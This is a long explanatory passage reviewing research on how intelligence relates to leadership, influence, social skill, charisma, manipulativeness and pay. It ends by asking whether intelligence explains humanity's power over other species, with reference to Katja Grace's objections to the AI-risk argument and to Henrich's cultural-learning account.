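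Achievements also varied widely among people of similar ability. One of the 320 accounted for 500 of the group's 872 musical productions, and seven people received more than three-quarters of all its research grants. Others had ordinary jobs, including a sergeant in the Marines and a regional director of a chauffeur service. Kell and colleagues conclude that motivation and opportunity are essential alongside ability.

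### What Terman's sample can show

In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected 1,528 children with IQs in roughly the top 1 per cent and followed them for decades. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021), some scholars cite his results as a sign that high ability does not guarantee later eminence. That is true and unsurprising, because the correlation between ability and eminence is well below 1.

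Terman's group was too small for its lack of world-famous geniuses to count as evidence that ability hardly matters. If one person in a million becomes that eminent, and eminence correlates with ability at 0.31, people in the top 1 per cent of ability would have about 20 times the usual chance, or one in 50,000. A group of 1,528 would then have only about a 3 per cent chance of including even one such person.

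### Why so few went into politics

Kell and colleagues list the occupations of many of the 320, and none is an elected office. The person closest to political power advised on national policy as a deputy assistant to the president of the United States.

This is less surprising than it looks, because the United States Congress has only 535 members, or about two for every million adults. A random group of 320 adults would have less than one chance in a thousand of including a member. Even if each were 20 times as likely as the average person to win a seat, the chance would be about one in 70. Few people also enter Congress before age 38. The study therefore cannot show whether exceptional intelligence helps or hinders a political career.

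The participants tended to choose careers that matched their greater strength. Those stronger in mathematics mostly went into science and engineering, those stronger verbally tended towards the arts and humanities, and lawyers fell in between. Almost all of them scored in the top 1 per cent on both parts of the test, so they could probably have managed the work in either field.

Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, followed 677 gifted children to the age of 50 and found that their abilities and preferences at 13 predicted the field in which they became eminent. The study's examples of eminence include professors, Fortune 500 executives, judges and award-winning writers, but no elected politicians.

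Few of the most intelligent people hold power, perhaps partly because they have attractive alternatives. A child selected for exceptional skill at mathematics is likely to find science absorbing, and science offers a good career without any need to win votes or manage a large staff. The studies of gifted children did not measure how well participants could have led others had they tried.

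## Do intelligent people become leaders, and are they liked?

People who score higher on intelligence tests are somewhat more likely to lead the groups they belong to, but the link is about as weak as the one between intelligence and income. There is also some evidence that employees can find a manager too clever for them. Whether others like very intelligent people is a separate question, because a person can have influence without being liked.

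### Test scores and leadership

*Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, is the main summary of the research. It combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, considerably lower than psychologists had believed. The figure rose to 0.27 after a correction for range restriction. Many studies use managers or officers, and employers and armies have already turned away most low scorers. The people in these samples therefore differ less in intelligence than the population does, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

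Even at the higher figure, leadership depends a great deal on other things. Someone with an IQ of 115 would be a stronger leader than someone with an IQ of 100 about 58 times out of 100, which is almost the same as their odds of having the higher income.

Some of the studies gave people a written test, while others asked observers how intelligent a person seemed. Leadership was more closely related to seeming intelligent than to scoring well on a test. Perhaps people choose leaders who look clever, whether or not they are. Leading may also make a person seem clever, since someone who watches a colleague run a meeting may conclude that the colleague is bright. Both explanations draw on what psychologists call implicit leadership theory, the idea that people have a mental picture of a typical leader, which includes intelligence, and judge others by how well they fit it.

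Impressions cannot be the whole story, however. Judge and colleagues found that intelligence correlated equally well with objective measures of leadership and with other people's opinions of it. For tested intelligence and opinions of the leader, the correlation was 0.17, according to Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

The link was also stronger when leaders were under less stress and more directive. This fits cognitive resource theory, which holds that a leader's intelligence helps a group only if the leader is calm enough to use it and tells the others what to do.

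Personality predicts leadership about as well as intelligence does. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) cite meta-analytic correlations of 0.21 for intelligence and 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and leader effectiveness. They point out that these meta-analyses examined one kind of trait at a time, so they couldn't show whether the effects were independent. If confident people also tend to score well on tests, for instance, part of the apparent effect of intelligence is due to confidence.

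### Speaking time

The person who talks most in a meeting often ends up leading it. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) explains the babble hypothesis, the idea that simply speaking more can make others see someone as the leader. A stronger version holds that only the quantity of talk matters, not its quality.

The correlation between speaking time and leadership is large but hard to interpret. Intelligent or outgoing people may talk more and lead more, and a group may let someone speak more because it already regards that person as its leader. Some earlier experiments dealt with this by controlling who could speak or what information people received, which made the groups unlike real ones. Studies of more natural groups did not always account for the members' traits or roles.

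MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied small groups under more realistic conditions, measured the members' intelligence and personality, and allowed statistically for the possibility that speaking time was partly a result of leadership. Speaking time still had a direct effect on who became the leader. So if two people are equally intelligent, the one who talks more is more likely to end up in charge. A later experiment, *Signaling with babble?*, used a different group task and several types of conversation, and again found that speaking time matters.

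Intelligence may still help a would-be leader. Intelligent people may have more to say, and so gain some of their influence by speaking more. A comparison of people with the same test scores cannot show this. The results also do not rule out an effect of the quality of what people say. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies from 1975 in which people who made better comments gained more influence.

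### Why influence might peak at a moderate gap

In 1985 Simonton, the psychologist who estimated the IQs of American presidents, published a mathematical theory of how much influence intelligence gives a person within a group. The theory consists of four models, each adding one assumption to the previous one.

He began with problem solving. If people follow whoever solves problems better than they do, a person's influence depends on the share of the group that is less intelligent. Someone of average intelligence outscores 50 per cent of the group, someone one standard deviation above average outscores 84 per cent, and someone two above outscores 98 per cent. More intelligence always helps in this model, but each step adds less than the one before.

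Simonton then took into account that leaders need to be understood. A very intelligent person may offer solutions that others cannot understand, use complicated language and seem aloof. He assumed that people can understand someone who scores up to about one standard deviation above them. A leader's potential followers are then the group members who score below the leader by no more than that amount. Their share of the group is largest, at 38 per cent, when the leader is only half a standard deviation above the average.

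The next assumption concerns rivals. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas and offer better ones. Simonton therefore subtracted the share of the group that scores above the leader from the share that can follow. If the leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, then

influence = [Φ(z) - Φ(z - 1)] - [1 - Φ(z)]

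The first bracket contains the people who can follow the leader, and the second contains the potential critics. The table gives the results for a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | -16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | +7 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
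| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

The difference is greatest where z = 0.5 + ln 2, about 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points) above the average. Below that level a leader has too many critics, and above it too few people understand what the leader is talking about.

The last model accounts for differences between groups. Members of a national parliament are more intelligent on average than members of a street gang, so the best IQ for a leader is higher in parliament. In the model, the best IQ is about 18 points above the group's average, or about 128 in a group that averages 110. A person with an IQ of 145 would have the most influence in a group that averages 127, such as a strong university department. This assumes that scores vary as much within the group as in the population. If their standard deviation were 10 points instead of 15, the best IQ would be about 12 points above the group's average.

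The best gap between a leader's intelligence and the group's also depends on what the group needs. If members mainly want encouragement and harmony, it matters most that they understand the leader, and the best gap is about half a standard deviation. If they have a hard technical problem to solve, the gap should be larger.

Most of the theory depends on the assumption that clever people cannot explain themselves better. Simonton argued that a leader who simplifies a message will seem condescending to some members and unsophisticated to others. This is doubtful as a general rule, since good teachers make difficult ideas clear without annoying anyone. If a leader can do that, the limit on understanding disappears, and the model reverts to one where more intelligence always gives more influence.

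### A test on 171 managers

More than thirty years passed before anyone tested the prediction directly. Antonakis and colleagues, including Simonton himself, recruited 379 mid-level managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. They worked in 30 countries, most often Switzerland. The managers were rated anonymously by 2,905 people. Most were subordinates, and the rest were peers and the manager's own boss. The companies' personnel departments chose the raters, so managers could not pick their friends.

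For practical reasons, only some of the managers took an intelligence test, and the main analysis covers 171 of them. They took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test that correlates highly with full-length ones. Their average IQ was about 111.

The raters described the managers' behaviour, not their results. Their questionnaires covered rewards for good work and two styles that people associate with good leaders. Transformational leadership means inspiring people, making them think and paying attention to them as individuals. Instrumental leadership means setting a strategy, helping people reach their goals and checking on the outcome.

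Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, the test publisher's figure for office workers, and so predicted that ratings would peak at a manager's IQ of 124. After allowing for personality, sex, age, company, country and year, they found that ratings rose steeply with intelligence at first, levelled off at an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The difference between 120 and 124 was small enough to be due to chance. The curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of good leadership. Satisfaction with the manager and the manager's rated effectiveness both peaked at about 119.

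The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about 40 of the 171 had IQs above 120, and about ten had IQs above 130. The analysis fitted a quadratic curve, which must turn down at some point after it starts to flatten, so it could show a decline where there was only a plateau. The test was in English, and some managers' scores probably reflected how well they knew the language. However, the curve remained when Antonakis and colleagues removed an extreme score, and including intelligence improved predictions for managers they had left out of the calculation.

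The study is also only a partial test of the theory. Antonakis and colleagues did not measure the subordinates' intelligence, so they could not check the theory's most distinctive prediction, that the peak moves up in cleverer groups. Even with the curve included, intelligence accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences in ratings. Agreeableness was a surprisingly strong predictor, which suggested to the researchers that these managers' jobs involved handling people more than solving technical problems.

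Antonakis and colleagues caution that the result does not prove high intelligence is useless to leaders. A manager whom subordinates find hard to follow may still make better decisions. They reject the claim in Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) that IQ points above 120 bring no measurable advantage, and they expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work is more strategic. Swedish chief executives' pay shows no plateau, which is consistent with that expectation.

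Elections may show the same split between effectiveness and popularity. Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's finding that the most brilliant American presidents tended to perform best but to win office by the narrowest margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who concluded in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". But hindsight may have affected the ratings of presidents' brilliance. Finnish voters, by contrast, favoured candidates who scored higher in arithmetic.

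### Dominance and prestige

People can gain influence because others respect or fear them. In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White called these routes prestige and dominance. Prestige goes to people with skills or knowledge worth copying. Others defer to them willingly, partly to stay close enough to learn. Dominance depends on intimidation and control over things others need, and it has close parallels among other primates.

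Many researchers had believed that only one of these routes works among adults. Some held that groups grant influence to competent and generous members and resist bullies, while others thought that human hierarchies rest largely on threats. Cheng and colleagues tested both views on 191 Canadian students in 36 groups of four to six strangers of the same sex. Each student first ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, with a bonus of $5 per person for a good answer.

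Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her", and two outside observers rated them from video recordings. Cheng and colleagues also measured influence without relying on opinion, by how close the group's final ranking was to the one each student had made alone. The table shows how these outcomes correlated with the dominance and prestige that group members saw in each other.

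| Outcome | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence on the group's ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, rated by group members | -0.06 | 0.73 |
| Liking, rated by outside observers | -0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige both led to influence within the same groups. The two were unrelated in this experiment, though *Dominance and Prestige* cites other research in which people who used one also tended to use the other. Only prestige was associated with being liked. Liking had little to do with real influence. Well-liked students seemed more influential to their groups, but a group's final answer was no closer to their private rankings than to anyone else's.

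The correlations are much weaker for influence on the ranking than for rated influence. The same students rated one another's prestige, dominance and influence, so their general impressions of each other could have affected all three ratings. The ranking measure is also flawed, because a student who agreed with the majority from the start would count as influential without having persuaded anyone.

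Dominance was also mild, averaging 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, as one would expect of strangers who had no power to hurt each other and would part after the session. Outside observers measured it by how "bossy and pushy" a student seemed. The experiment shows that pushy people can steer a short discussion, but it provides little evidence about bosses or dictators, who can do people real harm.

In a second experiment, 59 other students watched clips of the groups while a device tracked their eyes. They looked longer at people they considered dominant or prestigious, even after Cheng and colleagues allowed for how much each person spoke and where they sat. Speaking time correlated at 0.68 with how dominant a person seemed and at 0.35 with prestige, so it seems to matter for both kinds of status, but more for dominance.

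### Does ability bring prestige or dominance?

People grant prestige for skill and knowledge, so intelligence ought to help someone gain it. The available evidence suggests that it does, but is weak. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010) surveyed 191 people and found that their grades correlated at 0.24 with prestige and at 0.08 with dominance, which was not statistically different from zero. Participants reported their own grades and rated their own status, so those with a high opinion of themselves may have exaggerated both. Grades also depend on diligence, and conscientious participants reported more prestige.

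The same researchers then asked 91 male athletes on university teams to rate their teammates, which avoids self-flattery. They rated teammates with more prestige as better at sport, more intelligent, more socially skilled and better at giving advice. These ratings are again impressions, and an admired teammate may seem more intelligent than he is.

Different groups give prestige to different abilities, depending on what they value. In a small Amazonian society, prestige went to good hunters, good food producers, and generous people with many allies. Cheng and colleagues remark that an intelligent professor probably has little influence over a recreational football team compared with its star player. Intelligence brings respect only if it helps someone do something the group cares about, such as passing exams or correcting the accounts. This may help explain why intelligence and leadership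 correlate only modestly across many kinds of groups.

Dominance does not appear to require any particular intelligence. In the survey, it was associated with aggression and disagreeableness. The low correlation between dominance and grades gives no sign that cunning helps a person intimidate others without provoking a revolt, though it may well do so.

### Are very intelligent people unpopular?

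Brown, Wai and Chabris, whose surveys covered social life as well as work and health, found no sign that social outcomes get worse towards the top of the IQ scale, as they would if high intelligence generally made people unpopular. This is evidence against the popular stereotype that very clever children are friendless at school and grow into awkward adults. The samples were representative, so the result applies to ordinary bright pupils as well as to those on special programmes.

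What makes children popular changes as they grow up, so findings at one age may not apply at another. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2002 study by the psychologist Patricia Hawley in which children aged three to six rated coercive classmates as more likable, the opposite of what researchers find among adults. Ritch Savin-Williams found that physical fitness and threats were among the best predictors of influence between the ages of 9 and 13, but not between 14 and 17. A clever child who is small for their age may therefore have little standing at 10 and much more at 16.

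Among adults, the link between prestige and liking suggests that people do not generally resent ability. In the 2010 survey, people with more prestige also felt much more accepted by others, with a correlation of 0.59. But that doesn't show that students with good grades felt more accepted. Prestige has many sources, and its correlation with grades was 0.24, so clever students could have been slightly more or slightly less accepted than their classmates.

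The stereotype has most support at the highest levels of intelligence. Satisfaction with managers fell above an IQ of about 119, though this finding depends on the same few dozen people as the rest of the curve. The large surveys include too few exceptionally gifted children to show whether they are an exception.

Highly intelligent children could be lonely even if nobody disliked them. Suppose that children, like the group members in Simonton's model, find it hard to understand someone more than one standard deviation above them. In an ordinary class of 30, a child with an IQ of 130 would have four or five classmates who could easily understand them, while a child with an IQ of 145 would more often than not have none. In a selective school, the same child could have many.

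## Are charm and social skill part of intelligence, and what do they add to it?

Intelligent people are slightly better than average at reading others, but the link is so weak that many of them are worse than average. In Sweden, army psychologists' ratings of young men's personality and social skill predict their later pay at least as well as intelligence does. Social skill may make intelligence more or less useful to someone who wants power, depending on how the two work together.

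### Three possible relations

Suppose Anna is more intelligent than Ben and earns more. Her intelligence may help her understand her colleagues and win their goodwill, which may get her promoted. Intelligence would then raise her pay by improving her social skill, which statisticians call mediation. If that is the whole explanation, Anna will earn no more than a less intelligent person with the same social skill.

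Social skill may multiply the effect of intelligence. Good ideas have little effect if the person who has them cannot persuade anyone to adopt them, so intelligence is more useful to people who work well with others. Economists call abilities that increase each other's value complements.

The third possibility is that the abilities act separately. Each raises pay by the same amount whatever the level of the other, and Ben can make up for a lower IQ with charm. A simple equation covers all three cases:

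pay = a × intelligence + b × social skill + c × (intelligence × social skill)

Both abilities are measured in standard deviations from the average. Here a is the effect of intelligence on pay at average social skill, b is the effect of social skill at average intelligence, and c is the amount by which each ability raises the effect of the other. If the abilities act separately, a and b are positive and c is zero. If they are complements, c is positive. Under complete mediation, a and c are both zero, and intelligence affects pay only by improving social skill. That indirect effect equals b multiplied by the correlation between the two abilities, so mediation can be important only if the correlation is fairly high. More than one of these relations can hold partially at the same time.

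### How closely social and cognitive tests agree

The first tests of social intelligence were mostly written puzzles. In the Chapin Social Insight Test, for example, people read a description of a situation and chose the most perceptive of four interpretations. Scores on these early tests correlated so highly with IQ that critics thought the tests measured little else.

Later tests use photographs and recordings. In the Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity, people see or hear short clips of a woman and choose which of two descriptions fits what she is expressing. The test makers know what she was trying to convey, so each answer is right or wrong. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) pooled 38 samples with 2,988 people who had taken a test of this general kind and some measure of cognitive ability. The average correlation between the two was 0.19. It was 0.10 for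 the Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity and 0.21 for the other tests.

Bryan and Mayer (2021) compared a wider range of tests in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* They pooled 87 studies with 24,627 participants and separated reasoning about people, such as understanding emotions, from reasoning about things, such as numbers, shapes and abstract patterns.

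| Tests compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tests about things | 0.74 |
| Two tests about people | 0.43 |
| One about people and one about things | 0.29 |

These correlations are higher than Murphy and Hall's partly because Bryan and Mayer corrected for measurement error, which is large in many social tests. The correlation may be higher still in the general population, because two-thirds of the studies used college students, who differ less in intelligence than people in general do.

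If intelligence and social ability correlate at 0.29, people with an IQ of 130 would average 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in social ability, and about 27 per cent of them would be below the mean. Brilliant people who misread others therefore do exist, but they are a minority, and such people are less common among the very intelligent than among everyone else.

Tests about people correlate with one another much less than tests about things do. Bryan and Mayer found a correlation of only 0.23 between tests of social intelligence and tests of emotional intelligence, no higher than the correlation of either with tests about things. There may be no single social ability comparable to *g*, and someone who recognises emotions easily may still misjudge how a group will react.

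Murphy and Hall suggest several reasons why intelligence and social perception are correlated. Attention, and perhaps quick perception, helps people on both kinds of test. Intelligent people may also learn more from everyday encounters about what a tone of voice or a facial expression means. Only this last explanation would make intelligence a cause of social skill, and the correlations cannot show which explanation is right.

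All these tests measure how well people understand others, but they provide much less evidence about how well people influence them. A person can recognise that a colleague is annoyed without knowing what to do about it.

### Ability tests and self-ratings

Many studies of empathy and emotional intelligence don't test people but ask how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they can easily tell what others are feeling. These self-ratings barely predict measured ability. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that people's ratings of their own skill at reading others' thoughts and feelings accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in their test results, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. People's ratings of how strongly they share others' feelings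 predicted the results at least as well.

*QEPro* introduced an emotional intelligence test for French-speaking managers and reports the same division. Scores correlated at between 0.14 and 0.28 with a test of abstract reasoning, but at almost zero with the managers' ratings of their own emotional intelligence. The link with reasoning also depends on which ability test is used, since the paper cites a correlation of 0.60 between another emotional test and a reasoning test.

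Emotional intelligence scores from self-rating questionnaires are nearly unrelated to IQ, but scores from most ability tests are related to it. *TIE*, which introduces another ability test, classes self-ratings as measures of personality. Self-ratings may still predict success, because confidence affects how people behave, but they are poor evidence that someone is good with people.

### What Swedish employers pay for

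The Swedish army avoided self-ratings by having a psychologist interview every conscript. Lindqvist and Vestman linked the results to the men's later careers in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (2011). Their 2009 version of the paper covers 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974 and uses their 2006 wages.

The interview lasted about 25 minutes. The psychologist had the conscript's test results, school grades and answers to 70 to 80 questions about his friends, family and hobbies. From the interview and this information, the psychologist judged how well the conscript would cope with military service and, at the extreme, war. Psychologists gave high marks to men who were outgoing, persistent, independent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Social skill counted heavily because the army believed that soldiers keep fighting mainly out of loyalty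 to their group. This mark is separate from the leadership score described earlier, though the two correlate at 0.88.

Thirty psychologists who listened to recordings of the same thirty interviews gave similar marks, with a correlation of 0.85. But the mark combines social skill with persistence and calmness, so its effect on pay is not the effect of social skill alone.

Men earned about 9 per cent more if their noncognitive mark was one standard deviation higher, and about 5 per cent more if their cognitive mark was. These figures compare men with the same education, work experience and family background. Much of the effect of intelligence on pay comes through schooling, so holding education constant makes cognitive ability look less important relative to noncognitive ability. That probably explains why Bastani and colleagues, who did not hold education constant in their main estimates,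 found the two abilities about equally important for earnings.

Noncognitive ability mattered most for avoiding unemployment and low pay. One more standard deviation of noncognitive ability reduced a man's chance of receiving unemployment support by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for cognitive ability. It also reduced his chance of being among the lowest-paid tenth by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for cognitive ability. The 1.5-point effect fell to 0.2 once Lindqvist and Vestman took noncognitive ability into account.

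Noncognitive ability has the advantage in only part of the labour market. In Lindqvist and Vestman's published paper, cognitive ability was the stronger predictor of wages among skilled workers and of earnings above the median. In the 2009 version, managers had somewhat lower cognitive scores than other skilled workers but higher noncognitive ones, and their pay depended more on noncognitive ability.

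In the same data, the estimated effect of cognitive ability on wages falls from about 7 to about 5 per cent, or by roughly 30 per cent, when men with the same noncognitive mark are compared. Some of that fall may occur because intelligence makes a young man more confident or better with people, which in turn raises his wages. Some may come from a good home that improved both scores, or from psychologists who had already seen the men's test results and gave higher marks to those who had done well.

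### The rising value of social skill

Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2022), in *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill*, used Swedish registers to track the extra pay associated with higher scores on both conscription measures. Between 1992 and 2013, the extra pay for noncognitive ability roughly doubled, while the extra pay for cognitive ability stayed fairly stable and then fell modestly during the 2000s. If the two scores measured much the same ability, their value to employers should have moved together.

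Most of the increase came from the top of the wage distribution and from men with high noncognitive marks moving into better-paid occupations. Edin and colleagues reported in a 2017 version of their paper that these men increasingly entered occupations that also demand high cognitive ability. Noncognitive ability also became more important for promotion to leadership positions.

The American labour market changed in a similar way. The economist David Deming found that jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the workforce between 1980 and 2012 (*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, 2017). Jobs that require a lot of mathematics but less social interaction, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially fast in jobs that require both mathematical and social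 skill.

Deming also compared two surveys that followed young Americans of different generations into work. Using similar measures of skill in both, he found that social skills brought a much greater reward in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s.

Deming explains these trends with a model in which workers trade tasks so that each can concentrate on what they do relatively well. Social skill reduces the time and effort lost in coordinating with others. Suppose that every order a firm receives requires one analysis and one client visit. Anna can do six analyses or two visits a week, while Ben can do two analyses or six visits. If they work separately, each completes 1.5 orders a week, for a total of three. If Anna does all the analyses and Ben all the visits, they complete six. But if misunderstandings waste half of their work, they complete only three, the same as when they worked separately.

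Now suppose that Anna becomes twice as fast at analysis. If the two work apart, they complete only about 0.2 more orders a week, because Anna still has to make her own visits. If they cooperate perfectly, and Anna spends some of the time she saves helping with visits, they complete about 0.9 more. The same improvement in analysis adds about four times as many orders when they work well together, which is what it means for the two abilities to be complements.

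The growth of jobs that demand both skills fits this model, but the evidence is indirect. Technology or trade could have increased demand for such jobs for other reasons, and the return to social skill could have risen equally for everyone, regardless of intelligence.

### Managers appointed by lottery

In studies of real managers, it is hard to separate a manager's contribution from the quality of the team. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, separated the two in a large, preregistered laboratory experiment. They measured how well people worked individually, then randomly assigned each manager to several teams.

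Suppose the members' individual results predict team scores of 50, 60 and 40, and under one manager the three teams score 56, 63 and 46. They beat their predictions by 6, 3 and 6 points. One good result could be luck or chemistry, but an average gain of 5 points with different people suggests that the manager is responsible.

*How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that a good manager had about twice as much impact on a team's performance as a good worker. The best managers were good at allocating limited resources (economic decision-making) and solving unfamiliar problems (fluid intelligence). Gender, age and ethnicity did not predict performance.

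People who asked to be in charge did worse than managers appointed by lottery. Weidmann and colleagues put this down partly to the volunteers' overconfidence, especially about their social skills, which fits the weak relation between self-rated and tested empathy. Organisations that choose leaders from among volunteers may therefore choose worse ones. The same risk may apply to politics, since in Finland the wish to lead was the best predictor of which men stood for office.

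The laboratory results seem to carry over at least partly to real careers, even though a team of strangers has no history or office politics, and its manager doesn't have years to win the members' loyalty. Using LinkedIn profiles, Weidmann and colleagues found that people who managed well in the laboratory were substantially more likely to be promoted at work. They also measured the skills of store managers at a large retail firm. An increase of one standard deviation in manager quality was associated with $4.1 million more in annual sales per store, an increase of 25 per cent. The firm did not assign managers to stores at random, so some of the difference may reflect better managers getting better stores.

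### Can people learn charisma?

Charisma, the part of charm that inspires others to follow, seems to consist partly of techniques that people can learn. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti tested this in two studies in *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011). In the first, they randomly assigned 34 middle managers to training or a control group. More than 300 colleagues rated the managers beforehand, and a similar number did so three months later. In the second, 41 business students gave a speech on video, learned how to behave more charismatically, and gave the speech again six weeks later. A panel of 135 people rated the speeches.

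Training improved the ratings in these studies. According to the British Psychological Society, speeches with more charismatic tactics, such as metaphors and expressive gestures, were rated higher for trust, competence and influence. The society adds that the training took time and that beginners who overuse the tactics can end up parodying themselves.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment included only 34 managers. The students had no control group, so some may have improved simply because they were giving the speech a second time. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, classes the result of a 2026 repeat by Klüser and colleagues as mixed. Leaders again used more of the tactics after training, and their followers generally rated them more highly, but not on every outcome.

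If a course can make someone more charismatic without making them more intelligent, charisma must be at least partly separate from intelligence. Intelligence could still help indirectly, since intelligent people might learn the tactics it teaches faster. But someone who has always succeeded by being right may see little reason to practise gestures.

### Are manipulative people more intelligent?

People can also get their way by deceit. Psychologists call three traits the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse). The "evil genius" hypothesis is that people with these traits are more intelligent than average, perhaps because intelligence helps them get away with treating others badly. The opposite, "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate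 others to make up for their disadvantage.

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Dark Triad–intelligence Connection*, combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, reports that the correlations in that review ranged from -0.05 to 0.03, and those in a 2022 meta-analysis by Michels from -0.06 to 0.08. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs were somewhat less narcissistic but just as Machiavellian as everyone else.

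These studies mostly measure whether people are inclined to manipulate others, not how well they do it. Skilled manipulators may also hide their inclinations. Lindqvist and Vestman explain that Swedish army psychologists preferred interviews to questionnaires partly because an intelligent psychopath could work out which answers would lead to a military command. If the most intelligent manipulators lie on questionnaires, the true correlation will be higher than the studies suggest.

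If intelligence and manipulativeness are independent, about one person in 1,900 is still more than two standard deviations above average in both. But manipulation doesn't seem to help in most jobs. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, which drew on 245 samples, O'Boyle and colleagues found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy performed worse at work. That result is about how well ordinary employees do their jobs, not about who gains power.

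### Which relation fits pay, and which fits leadership

The evidence mainly favours the view that intelligence and social skill affect pay separately. Intelligence and noncognitive ability each predict wages among men who are equal on the other, and the two correlate at only 0.39 in the Swedish data. Intelligence may also raise pay by improving social skill, but this can explain a modest part of its effect at most. The correlation between social and cognitive ability is 0.29. So even if one standard deviation of pure social skill were worth the full 9 per cent that Lindqvist and Vestman found for the broader noncognitive mark, a standard deviation of intelligence would add only about 2.6 per cent to pay through social skill.

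Intelligence and social skill probably also complement each other, increasingly so, in skilled jobs that depend on teamwork. The fact that chief executives tend to score well on both is not further evidence for this, because a board that simply added up the two scores would also choose people who are good at both. Better evidence would be a finding that an extra IQ point raises pay more among socially skilled people than among others in the same kind of job.

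Social skill may explain more of intelligence's effect on who becomes a leader than of its effect on how well leaders do the job. If one standard deviation of social skill raised a person's standing as a leader by 0.3 of a standard deviation, social skill would account for about 0.09, or a third, of the 0.27 correlation between intelligence and leadership. Talking a lot, wanting to lead and using charismatic tactics also help people become leaders, and none of them requires much intelligence.

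Once someone is in charge, intelligence seems to help directly by improving their decisions. The best managers in the experiment by Weidmann and colleagues were good at allocating resources and solving problems. Those who put themselves forward overestimated their social skills. Charm might still make an intelligent manager more effective over several years, when employees can decide whether to stay and how hard to work, but a laboratory experiment is too short to show this.

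## Does intelligence give power to groups and species more than to individuals?

Among people, intelligence is only loosely related to wealth and leadership. Between species the link looks much stronger, because humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens human existence, Katja Grace (2022) thinks humans owe most of their power to inherited knowledge and cooperation. She therefore disagrees with the common practice of introducing AI risk by saying that humanity triumphed over other animals because it is more intelligent. People who give this explanation infer that something more intelligent still would triumph over humanity.

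### Bigger brains or shared knowledge

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of great apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, the larger brain made humans better at every kind of mental task, from memory to planning. But more intelligent species are not in general more powerful than less intelligent ones, and Grace gives the example of elephants, which do not rule gnats.

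The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a rival account in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people copy one another so well that useful discoveries build up over generations, until a group has tools and customs that none of its members could have invented. Henrich points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's crew died in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit families had long raised children. The sailors were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but nobody had taught them how to hunt seals through the ice.

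Accumulated knowledge still requires minds that can absorb and improve it. The two accounts differ over whether those minds are special for their greater mental power in general or for a particular talent for learning from others.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. They should have led by a similar margin on every test if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tests if humans have a special talent for culture. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

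| Area | Test | Toddlers | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Space | Track a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Space | Track a reward after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Space | Track a reward after it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Quantity | Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Quantity | Pick the larger amount after additions | 64 | 69 | 61 |
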